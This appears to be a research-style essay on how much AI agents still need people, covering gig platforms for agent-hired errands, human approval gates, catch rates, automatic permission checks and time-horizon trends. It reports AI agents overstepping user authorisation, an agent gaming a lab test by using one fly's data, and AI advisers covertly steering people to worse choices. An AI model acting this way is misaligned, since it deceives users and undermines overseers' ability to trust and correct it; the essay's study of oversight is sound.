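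Agents with no physical work to organise have also lost money. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five online businesses for 77 hours, with $1,000 for each business and no human help. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 lost money and that GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Few human founders would make a profit in their first three days either, so the test gives little idea of how the businesses would have done in a year.

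### Hiring by the errand

RentAHuman, a marketplace launched on 1 February 2026, lets agents hire people for single errands. People list their skills and hourly rates, and an agent can book and pay them through software. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* lists making deliveries, taking photographs and attending events as typical jobs. Semafor reported that one agent helping to run a convention noticed the beer was running low and paid someone to bring more.

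The platform counted 539,000 registered workers within two weeks, according to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), and later more than 776,000, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). Many of them probably never found work. The reporter in Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) earned nothing. Landes's *Rent-a-Human* describes an early job, collecting a parcel for $40, that drew 30 applicants but still had not been done.

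Most employers on RentAHuman appear to be people rather than agents. For *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), coders read 779 job listings, all but one from RentAHuman, as they stood on 31 May. The platforms labelled the employer as human in 676 of them and as an agent or bot in 72. Those labels are partly self-reported and don't show who designed or supervised a job. Requesters had already cancelled 404 of the listings, and the audit didn't cover what happened with the rest.

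Almost half of the listings (48.5%) required someone to do something in the physical world. The share was 75% for employers labeled as agents and 45% for those labeled as human. Agents also asked for photographs as proof more often (in 57% of listings, compared with 35%), perhaps because they can't inspect the work in person. However, the 72 agent listings came from only 20 account names, and 30 of those listings were for research fieldwork, so a few unusual employers could account for the whole difference between agents and humans.

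Suppose the workshop's agent offers €150 for someone to visit the shed, start the machine and send six photographs. When the spindle starts, the visitor smells burning, which no photograph will show. The agent will decide whether to buy the machine without knowing this unless he mentions it. If it pays on receipt of the photographs, he gains nothing by mentioning the smell, and any questions might delay his money. The agent would do better to ask what else he noticed, and to pay him the same if he advises against buying or stops because the machine looks unsafe.

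Carson can ignore an instruction more easily than this visitor can, because Andon Labs legally employs him and guarantees his pay. How much a person on the spot can correct an agent depends partly on whether they would lose money by speaking up or refusing.

Workers may not know enough about a job to recognize that it is part of something harmful. Zhu and Cai point out that steps that look harmless one by one can add up to something dangerous, so a marketplace has to check combinations of jobs. A person who agrees to photograph one door can't tell that the same agent has hired nine others to photograph the rest of the building. Zhu and Cai also want marketplaces to verify workers' evidence without invasive surveillance. In YeckehZaare's audit, 31% of the listings asked workers to prove their identity.

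### Robots, sensors and automated laboratories

A better language model could keep track of how many gloves it has bought, but it still couldn't do physical work such as carrying the box. Petersson told Fortune that there is no API (software connection) for a coffee maker. Machines that can handle objects and sense their surroundings reduce the need for people on the spot, but they still work less well in unfamiliar places.

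In early 2025, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tried π0, a general-purpose model for controlling robots, on everyday tasks in their own laboratory. In about 300 attempts, it got about 42% of the way through a task on average. In October 2025, Andon Labs published Butter-Bench, which tests whether language models can direct a robot vacuum cleaner through the steps of delivering butter to someone. The best model scored 40%, and people averaged 95%. A better language model would therefore make a robot more useful, but it can't replace the robot. Both results are more than a year old, and newer systems may do considerably better.

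An inspection has many steps, so a robot would need to be very reliable at each one. If it gets each of 20 steps right 98% of the time, and any failure spoils the visit, it completes about 67% of its visits (0.98²⁰). At 99.5% per step, it completes about 90%.

Laboratories avoid much of this difficulty, since a robot there can handle the same plates in the same positions every day. Reuters found in September 2026 that Anthropic had set up a robot-operated biology laboratory in the US and planned to have Claude guide the robots through experiments (Phelan, 2026, *While Issuing Warnings About AI-Made Bioweapons, Anthropic Quietly Set Up an AI-Run*). It makes sense to build a room around robots if they will run thousands of experiments in it, but not to rebuild a shed for one inspection.

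Sensors are a cheaper substitute for a mechanic's visit. If the seller clamped a vibration sensor to the spindle, the agent might learn more from the readings than a mechanic would by ear. But the seller would choose when to take the readings, and could take them from a different machine. The visit is worth paying for partly because the mechanic works for the buyer.

According to its company page at the startup investor Y Combinator, RentAHuman expects AI to increase demand for human work, and its workers collect data for AI and robotics companies. If that data makes robots better at errands, some of these workers are helping to automate their own jobs.

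### Presence that the law requires

A change in the rules can also remove the need for someone to be present in person. In *remote notarisation*, the signer appears before the notary by video. The notary checks an identity document, watches the signing and usually keeps a recording. Virginia passed the first US law allowing this in 2011, and most other states have followed. Founders of a German limited company have also been able to appear by video since August 2022.

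Remote notarisation removes the need to travel, but a person still makes the decision, because the notary can refuse. The notary may be less likely to refuse when they should, since a camera won't necessarily show a relative standing behind the laptop and telling the signer what to do.

Lawmakers can also bring back a requirement for physical presence. During the pandemic, England and Wales let witnesses watch the signing of a will by video, but that permission expired at the end of January 2024, so witnesses must again be there in person. Convincing fake video gives lawmakers another reason to require physical presence, so better AI could increase the demand for it in law even as robots reduce it elsewhere.

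### Whether care needs a person

Caring for someone includes lifting them and noticing that they are in pain, and machines may learn to do both. There is more dispute about whether machines can also provide company. Robert and Linda Sparrow argued in 2006 that robots cannot meet old people's social and emotional needs, because a robot doesn't care about anyone. If the value of care lies in a person giving it, the need for human carers won't shrink however good robots become.

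The opposing view is that care is good if it makes the patient better off. Some people would rather have a machine wash them because they don't feel embarrassed in front of it. For someone who gets one visit a week, the alternative to a machine's company is often no company. In a 2024 study, Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak found that people felt more heard after reading replies written by AI than after reading replies by humans.

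But the participants felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI. This could be a prejudice that will fade as people get used to such replies. Or they may have wanted a person to have listened, in which case better wording wouldn't help. The study used written messages, so it can't settle what a patient would want at the bedside.

The workshop's agent could hire someone through RentAHuman to have coffee with the seller. The seller might enjoy the hour, but less so if the person hired then asked her to pose for a photograph to prove he had done the job. Payment alone doesn't spoil the company, since nurses are also paid and patients still value theirs. But a nurse can decide to stay another ten minutes because a patient seems low, and the patient may value that time because the nurse could have left.

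## How well people decide when an agent asks them

The calculations for the cutting tools assumed that a distracted owner catches half of the bad purchases. An approval gate is of little use if the true figure is much lower, and nobody has measured it for most gates. Companies that build agents usually report how often people approve requests, but we can't tell from that how often they were right to approve them.

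### What an approval rate can show

There are three ways to measure a reviewer. The *approval rate* is the share of requests she approves. The *catch rate* is the share of bad acts she blocks (*q* in the formula for a fallible reviewer). The *effect on the outcome* is how much better or worse things turn out with her decision than without it.

Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, by default asked users for approval before running commands or changing files. Users approved 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

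A high approval rate isn't evidence of carelessness by itself. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 requests are harmless and 50 are bad. A perfect reviewer would approve 95% of them, so someone who approves 93% is refusing more often than she should. Three very different reviewers could all have that rate:

| Reviewer | Bad acts she refuses (of 50) | Harmless acts she refuses (of 950) | Approval rate | Catch rate |
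|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything and is slightly too cautious | 50 | 20 | 93% | 100% |
| Refuses 7% of requests at random | 3.5 on average | 66.5 on average | 93% | 7% |
| Worries about the wrong things | 0 | 70 | 93% | 0% |

The approval rate limits the share of bad requests a person can catch. If 5% of requests are bad, someone who refuses 3% of requests can catch at most 60% of the bad ones. But if only 1% are bad, the same person could be catching all of them.

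Claude Code's users also reject 39% of the plans it shows them. This suggests they review plans more carefully than single commands, although plans may give them more to object to.

### How many bad acts people catch

To measure how often people catch bad requests, researchers need to know beforehand which requests are bad. The claim that people miss about a third of risky commands appears to come from a browser game in which players approve or deny a programming agent's commands against the clock. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* covers 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 runs of the game. Players missed 12% of the obviously destructive commands, but 35% of those that went beyond the task, for example by reading stored passwords.

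Some players did well only by blocking almost everything. About 35% caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. In 45% of cases, players also refused a routine command that deletes old build files.

Roughly a third of the commands in the game were threats, and players knew to look for them. Anthropic's test was closer to ordinary work. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

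The two results probably differ partly because people are worse at finding rare things. In a 2005 experiment on visual search, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. An agent's bad acts are usually rare, so the game probably makes reviewers look better than they are.

Anthropic's test may understate how well people decide, because the testers were not working on their own projects. A developer might look harder at a command that could delete her company's database. Anthropic also used the result to justify changing its product, so an independent replication would be valuable.

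A low catch rate greatly increases how often an agent must err before asking is worthwhile. Suppose the workshop owner catches 13.6% of bad purchases instead of half, and still blocks one good purchase in twenty. With a possible loss of €50, asking her is worthwhile only if the agent's error rate is above about 7%, compared with 2% before.

People who carefully review an agent's finished work may still approve its actions with little scrutiny. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Reviewing the code can't make up for this, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code.

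Developers who knew of security or privacy problems approved actions without close review more often than developers who didn't know of any. They may have used agents more, but the result gives little reason to think that warnings are enough. The share of careless approvals may also be higher than developers report. In a preliminary study of 12 people, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that the participants often didn't notice when their oversight had lapsed.

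### Whether the outcome improves

As with the distracted owner, a reviewer can catch some bad acts and still make the overall result worse. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments that compared people working with AI, people alone and AI alone. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

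The losses were mainly in tasks where people had to choose between options, as they do at an approval gate. Combining people and AI tended to produce gains when the people alone were better than the AI, and losses when the AI was better. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so they are better evidence of how people use advice than of how today's agents perform.

Radiologists can give AI too little weight as well as too much. In a 2023 experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, 180 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI alone was more accurate than most of them, but seeing its predictions didn't make them more accurate on average, partly because they relied too much on their own reading.

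In another 2023 study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of them wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. The drop was larger for inexperienced radiologists, from 80% to 20%.

A large Swedish trial had better results by using AI to decide which mammograms needed a second reader. It randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, one radiologist read every mammogram, a second also read those the AI scored as riskier, and the AI marked suspicious areas for them. Radiologists detected 29% more cancers in the AI group and did 44% less reading. Follow-up results in 2026 showed no increase in cancers that appeared between screenings.

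People often depend on an agent for the analysis as well as the advice. In an October 2026 trial reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professional analysts work with an agent to recommend whether to roll out a policy or drop it. The analysis involved four decisions, each with two defensible options. A coin flip determined which option the agent favoured, and the agent made the best honest case for it.

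The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Without the agent's influence, they would have matched the coin flips that set its preferences 50% of the time. The four coin flips alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. Following the agent wasn't a mistake, because both options were defensible, so the trial doesn't measure how often people catch an agent's mistakes. The trial shows that an agent's preferences can determine most of the outcomes even when people formally make every decision.

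More than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When the analysts justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. If the workshop's agent argues well for one of two milling machines, the owner may approve that machine and believe she would have picked it anyway.

The influence is more worrying if the agent has a different goal from the person it advises. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about everyday choices, such as which fitness tracker to buy. Advisers with hidden instructions to promote a worse option raised the odds that people would prefer it by roughly five to eight times. In the financial scenarios, 79% to 87% of participants still called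 these advisers helpful. Asking users whether an agent's explanations were helpful is therefore a poor way to find out whether they made a good decision.

Supervision can still improve results. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested agents on web pages designed to manipulate visitors into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. Human oversight helped the agents avoid more of these manipulations, but it required more mental effort from the supervisors. A person who can see the web page has evidence independent of the agent, which the analysts and the users of the misleading advisers largely lacked.

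### A right answer by the wrong method

Even an expert who checks the result may miss a mistake in how the agent reached it. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) reports on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where scientists were testing agents on routine research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the flies.

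Instead, the agent used one fly's data for the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed the test. The team discovered the shortcut only when it reviewed the agent's steps. With a less typical fly, the same method would have given a wrong answer. The workshop's agent could similarly arrive at a fair price for a milling machine from a single listing, and the owner would have no reason to object.

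In another task, agents had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher first looked at a graph of the left and right legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so if the lines don't alternate, something has gone wrong. This check takes seconds, but only someone who knows how flies walk would think of it.

Human review doesn't catch every error. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that overlooks this can shift every label by one video frame. The program still runs without errors, and the graph looks plausible.

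Reading everything an agent did is often impractical. Passi and Singh cite a system in which five agents exchanged 90 messages (7,230 words) to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart. They argue that to intervene effectively, a person must know what the system can do, see what it is doing and have control over it. In the systems they observed, developers more often provided buttons for intervening than the knowledge needed to use them. A person given only a button may end up in a "moral crumple zone", blamed for failures they had little ability to prevent.

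The laboratory's scientists ran their project to find agents' mistakes. Someone who just wants the numbers for a paper would probably find fewer.

### Bias, fatigue and lost skill

*Automation bias* is the tendency to give a machine's suggestion more weight than it deserves. It can affect even the first decision a person makes. The radiologists who followed wrong suggestions had not spent the day approving harmless requests, and quite a few were experts.

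Approval fatigue grows with the number of requests. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test fits this, but it may partly reflect who received the dangerous command late, because testers who click without reading get through 50 requests sooner than those who read each one.

Fatigue can also lead people to turn off approval requests. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code's users have either used the mode that skips permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer. If a developer adds more approval requests to make an agent safer, some users may respond by turning them all off.

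People lose skill more slowly. If the agent prices every job for two years, the workshop owner may no longer notice that a quote for steel is too high. She could be alert and sceptical of the agent and still approve the quote.

Some of the best evidence for lost skill comes from medicine. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four endoscopy centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time before the centres introduced it and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. It also measured how well doctors did a task themselves, which is not quite the same as how well they check a machine's work.

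It matters which of the three is at work, because a remedy for one may not help with the others. Halving the number of requests should reduce the owner's fatigue, but it won't make her less inclined to trust the agent's recommendation or help her remember what steel costs. She might address that by pricing one job a month herself before looking at the agent's figure.

### Changing the request

People rely less on a wrong suggestion if they have to think first. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos compared ordinary AI explanations with designs meant to make participants think, such as requiring them to decide before they saw the AI's answer. These designs reduced reliance on wrong answers, but participants liked the most effective ones least. The workshop's agent could show the owner both milling machines and ask which she prefers before it gives its own view.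 She would probably find this tiresome when the purchase is only cutting fluid, so it is best kept for large purchases.

The timing of a request can also matter. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 people worked with agents on multi-step tasks. Confirming at intermediate steps cut the time to complete a task by 13.5% compared with confirming only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. An early check can save time because the agent has less to redo after a mistake. These results don't establish that people caught more mistakes.

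An agent can also ask people to approve a whole plan instead of each command. This reduces the number of requests, but people can approve a plan as carelessly as a command. *Waypoint* (2026) cites a programming system whose users approved 82% of its plans, and research in which reviewing a plausible plan increased misplaced trust. It also points out that a list of steps doesn't show which steps rest on guesses. For example, "Book the haulier for Tuesday" reads the same whether the agent has confirmed the date with the seller or assumed it.

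The most important fact should be in the request itself. Readers are more likely to notice "This sends your customer list to an outside company" there than in three pages of reasoning that mention it once. For three commands in the browser game, the evidence of danger was in the history displayed just above the request. Players missed these attacks 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for similar attacks. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners said they skipped or gave up on the reasoning that agents displayed because there was too much of it or it took too long to read. One said that following it closely would make them "more of a maintainer of AI" than a user.

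A request can also offer more options than yes and no, as some of Magentic-UI's users suggested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an Amazon system that can hand an action back to a person, who can change its details or add context before it goes ahead. This design is sensible, but its existence isn't evidence that it helps people catch more mistakes.

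Zhu and Cai argue that tests of oversight should measure detection, the quality of interventions, time, mental load and recovery, and not just whether a system has an approval button. A company could measure detection by occasionally inserting fake bad requests, which have no effect if someone approves them, and recording what share its reviewers catch. Airports do something similar by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. The fake requests might also keep reviewers more alert because bad requests would no longer be so rare.

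### Letting a second model approve

If people approve almost everything, a developer can have a second model check each action instead. Claude Code's *auto mode* works this way, and Anthropic began making it the default in August 2026. In tests Anthropic published in March, auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for its employees. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is roughly 9% to 30%.

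In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but treated a hint as consent. It would be like letting the agent cancel a contract because the workshop owner had said "sort out the suppliers". The hard part was judging how far the permission extended, which can also be hard for people.

Because harmless acts far outnumber bad ones, a check that blocks only 0.4% of harmless acts can still block more of them than bad ones. Suppose one act in 1,000 is bad. Out of 10,000 acts, the check would block about 8 of the 10 bad ones and 40 harmless ones. A person who reviewed only those 48 blocked acts would have far fewer requests to answer, and about one in six would be bad instead of one in 1,000. However, she would never see the two bad acts that the check let through.

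Anthropic also ran auto mode on the dangerous commands from its study of 1,053 testers. Auto mode blocked 89% of them, while the testers blocked 13.6%. It stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers stopped only six that it had allowed. Adding the testers' vetoes to auto mode's would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful act that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how risky their work was.

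*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a significantly higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that the automatic check is better than constantly asking people, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims that the check resists attacks.

None of these results compares auto mode with attentive people. The 52 acts can't provide that comparison because they came from sessions in which an employee had refused the act or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes any overreaching that everybody missed. A fair trial would give a few well-written requests and enough time to developers who know the project and would have to deal with any damage, then run the automatic check on the same acts. It would also count how many good acts the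 developers and the check each blocked.

Such people might do much better than 13.6%. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action, and in August it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

A second model also can't give the owner's consent, even if it judges perfectly whether her instructions cover an act.

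## Whether more capable agents need people less

As the workshop's agent becomes more skilled, it will find facts it used to ask about and make fewer mistakes for a reviewer to catch. It still won't be able to give itself permission to borrow, or compensate anyone with money it doesn't have. How much the owner can reduce her involvement also depends on how much more work she gives the agent once she sees that it does well.

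### Three answers

The case that agents will need people less is strongest in software. Management professor Ethan Mollick describes the "Software Factory" at the company StrongDM in *Agency and agents* (One Useful Thing, August 2026). Its rules are that no human writes or reviews the code, though people still decide what to build. Instead of using human reviewers, StrongDM tests each program in realistic scenarios, which it keeps apart from the code so that the agents can't tailor the program to them. The tests use imitations of services such as Slack, so failures do no harm.

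If such tests catch more defects than a person reading the code would, that reading adds delay without making the code safer. Programmers once checked the machine code their compilers produced, and hardly any do now. But this approach needs tests that are easy to repeat and errors that the next release can fix. The workshop can't test a milling machine purchase this way, because it can't repeat the deal to see how often it goes wrong.

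In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues argue that the more control people give an agent, the more risk people face. They compare the benefits and risks of agents at different levels of autonomy, and worry most about safety because a failure can kill people. In one of their examples, from 1980, computers wrongly reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and people found the error by comparing different warning systems. A better computer would raise fewer false alarms, but if it could also launch missiles, a single false alarm might lead it to launch them.

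Handing control to a machine can reduce risk if the machine makes fewer mistakes than the person, as with automatic emergency braking. This is an obvious objection to the argument against full autonomy, but that argument is more convincing for an agent with wide access, because nobody can list in advance everything it might do. The argument also leaves room for agents that need people less often than today's do, as long as they aren't fully autonomous. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability. A developer can build a very skilled agent that still waits for approval.

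Mollick doesn't think most organisations should copy StrongDM. He and his research partner, Lilach Mollick, propose a "Twilight Factory", in which agents do most of the work and one of them decides when to involve people. That agent should seek approval before spending money or contacting outsiders, and consult specialists where AI still lags behind them. It should also ask people for ideas, because AI's ideas tend to be similar. It should bring people some decisions simply because they are interesting, since people left with only approvals and failures would lose the practice that builds judgement.

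More capable agents may weaken some of these reasons for involving people. Mollick's own research found that better prompting can make AI ideas almost as varied as people's. The last reason, keeping work interesting for staff, doesn't depend on any weakness in the agent, but a firm trying to cut costs may not care about it.

In a 2025 essay on AI as a "normal technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that people will spend a growing share of their work controlling AI as it takes over more tasks, much as industrial workers went from making things by hand to running machines. On this view, the workshop owner would stop approving orders of cutting fluid and spend the time deciding which customers to pursue.

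### How people supervise Claude Code

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's records of how people use its agents. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) covers whole Claude Code sessions and 998,481 individual tool calls by agents that customers built on Anthropic's models.

Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. These figures are the study's best support for the view that more capable agents need less human involvement.

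Figures for all users show that people supervise agents differently as they gain experience. In the table, a *turn* lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with every action approved automatically | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

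Anthropic's explanation is that newer users approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

On the most complex tasks, the agent also asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. If people give a better agent harder work, it may therefore ask as many questions as before.

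Anthropic also had Claude sort 500,000 of the agent's stops and 500,000 interruptions by their cause. These were the most common:

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
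| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To get missing passwords or access | 12% | The user wanted to do the next step | 7% |
| To get approval or confirmation | 11% | The requirements had changed | 5% |

Only 11% of the agent's stops were requests for approval. A more skilled agent could run more of its own diagnostic tests and would need no help choosing an approach when one is plainly better. It would still have to ask when the choice depends on the user's preferences. Many of the interruptions had little to do with preventing harm, so a high interruption rate isn't proof of careful oversight.

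Claude classified 73% of tool calls by agents that customers built as having some human involvement, and 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the true rates of involvement may be lower.

The 0.8% is less reassuring than it looks, because at that rate an agent that makes 1,000 tool calls a day would take eight irreversible actions. The sample also counts calls rather than jobs, so an agent that edits a program 500 times counts 500 times as much as one that makes a single payment.

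This does not prove that better models caused the fall in interventions. Anthropic's staff may have learned to write clearer instructions, and the software around the model was also improving. The longest turns, those at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth, but if model capability were the only cause, it should have jumped with each new model. The longest turns then became somewhat shorter, and the typical turn still lasted only about 45 seconds.

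The study also didn't measure what the interventions prevented. A fall from 5.4 to 3.3 could mean that the agent made fewer mistakes or that people noticed fewer of them. The doubled success rate suggests that the agent made fewer, but Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded. Anthropic could see only its own models, used mostly for programming, where people can run the result and see whether it works. In other work, such as drafting contracts, a mistake may go unnoticed for years.

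### Later figures

A second report, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each instruction led to about ten actions.

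This is roughly the division of labour that Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. But the 70% and 20% are averages for the whole seven months, so they can't show that people's decisions were moving in that direction. Every decision also counts equally in these figures, although one choice of what to build may matter more than 50 choices of file.

The agent did more per instruction, and succeeded more often, when its user understood the task. Each instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for people with at least intermediate knowledge. When a session ran into trouble, 4% of novices and 15% of experts still reached verified success. Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so a session that went well could have made its user look more expert.

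If these differences are real, knowledgeable people were still adding something the agent lacked. Most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels, so a workshop owner may not need to be an expert programmer to direct an agent well, though she does need to know what the program is for.

Since then, Anthropic has changed how often its agent asks for approval. When it made auto mode the default, Anthropic reported that by August 2026 a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. In auto mode, the agent goes back to asking for manual approval only after the automatic check has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its Claude apps.

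The number of approvals will therefore fall even if the model doesn't improve. A count of approval requests now mostly reflects a product setting, so finding out whether people have become less necessary will require measuring what happens without them.

### A smaller share of a larger number

Suppose the workshop's agent takes 100 actions a month and the owner has to decide 20% of them, which is 20 decisions. Two years later, the agent has improved so much that she has to decide only 2%, but she now lets it take 2,000 actions a month, so she has 40 decisions to make.

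number of decisions = number of acts × share that need a person

The number of acts that need a person rises whenever the total grows by a larger factor than the share needing a person shrinks. Here, the share fell tenfold and the total grew twentyfold, so her workload doubled. Someone who looked only at the share would conclude that she was barely involved anymore.

Anthropic's staff intervened 39% less per session, so if they ran 64% more sessions, they would have intervened as many times in total as before. Anthropic didn't report how many sessions they ran. It did report that the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026, but new users add supervisors as well as sessions.

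Automatic checks can also shift work to other people. Anthropic found that, among business customers who adopted auto mode, its users produced about 25% more *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague usually reviews. Those users answer fewer questions during a session, but their colleagues may have more finished work to review. The comparison wasn't controlled, and busier programmers may be more likely to choose auto mode.

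The owner's available time limits how many decisions she can make. If she has an hour a month and each decision takes three minutes, she can make 20. If the agent performs 2,000 acts a month, she has to reduce the share that needs her to 1%, spend less time on each decision, or give the agent less to do. Standing permissions reduce that share even if the agent doesn't improve, because one decision covers a whole class of acts.

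The share of acts that a person decides also depends on what counts as an act. If an agent completes a purchase in 30 small steps instead of three, the share is lower, although the owner decides the same thing. Her workload is easier to compare over time if she counts her decisions and records how long each takes.

### What time horizons add

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their progress by *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In March 2025, the longest time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year.

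If the owner also gave her agent ten times as many actions to perform each year as the year before, the share that needed her would have to fall by a factor of ten each year to keep her workload level. Delegated work may not grow as fast as the agent's skill. In its February study, Anthropic concluded that people gave its agents less freedom than the agents could handle.

An agent with a 27-hour horizon fails half of the tasks of that length, so the horizon isn't a length of time it can safely work unsupervised. Suppose a firm gives its agent 20 tasks a month, each of a length the agent can complete half the time. The agent would have failed about ten one-hour tasks a month in March 2025, and would fail about ten 27-hour tasks a month in November 2026. The firm would have just as many failures to find, but each would affect far more work.

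If the firm had kept to one-hour tasks, failures would have become much rarer and it might have stopped checking. Whether a more capable agent needs people less therefore depends on which tasks people give it. They will need to check less if they keep assigning the same tasks, but they may never notice that the agent has become more reliable if they always assign tasks at the limit of its ability.

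The trend holds up better than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), which used data on 228 tasks and 26 models, found that a tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 is much easier than a tenfold increase from 30 minutes to five hours.

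Real work appears to be harder for agents than benchmarks are. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates of the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. Estimates from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI had measured in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from requests that are vague or impossible to fulfil. But a person has to clarify vague requests, so an estimate of how much agents need people should include them.

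Models also do less well where success is a matter of judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction for now, but Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so people may not keep this advantage.

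### Skill without trustworthiness

An agent is *trustworthy* if it does what its principal wants, even when nobody is watching and doing something else would score better. A more capable agent isn't necessarily more trustworthy, and its lapses are more dangerous.

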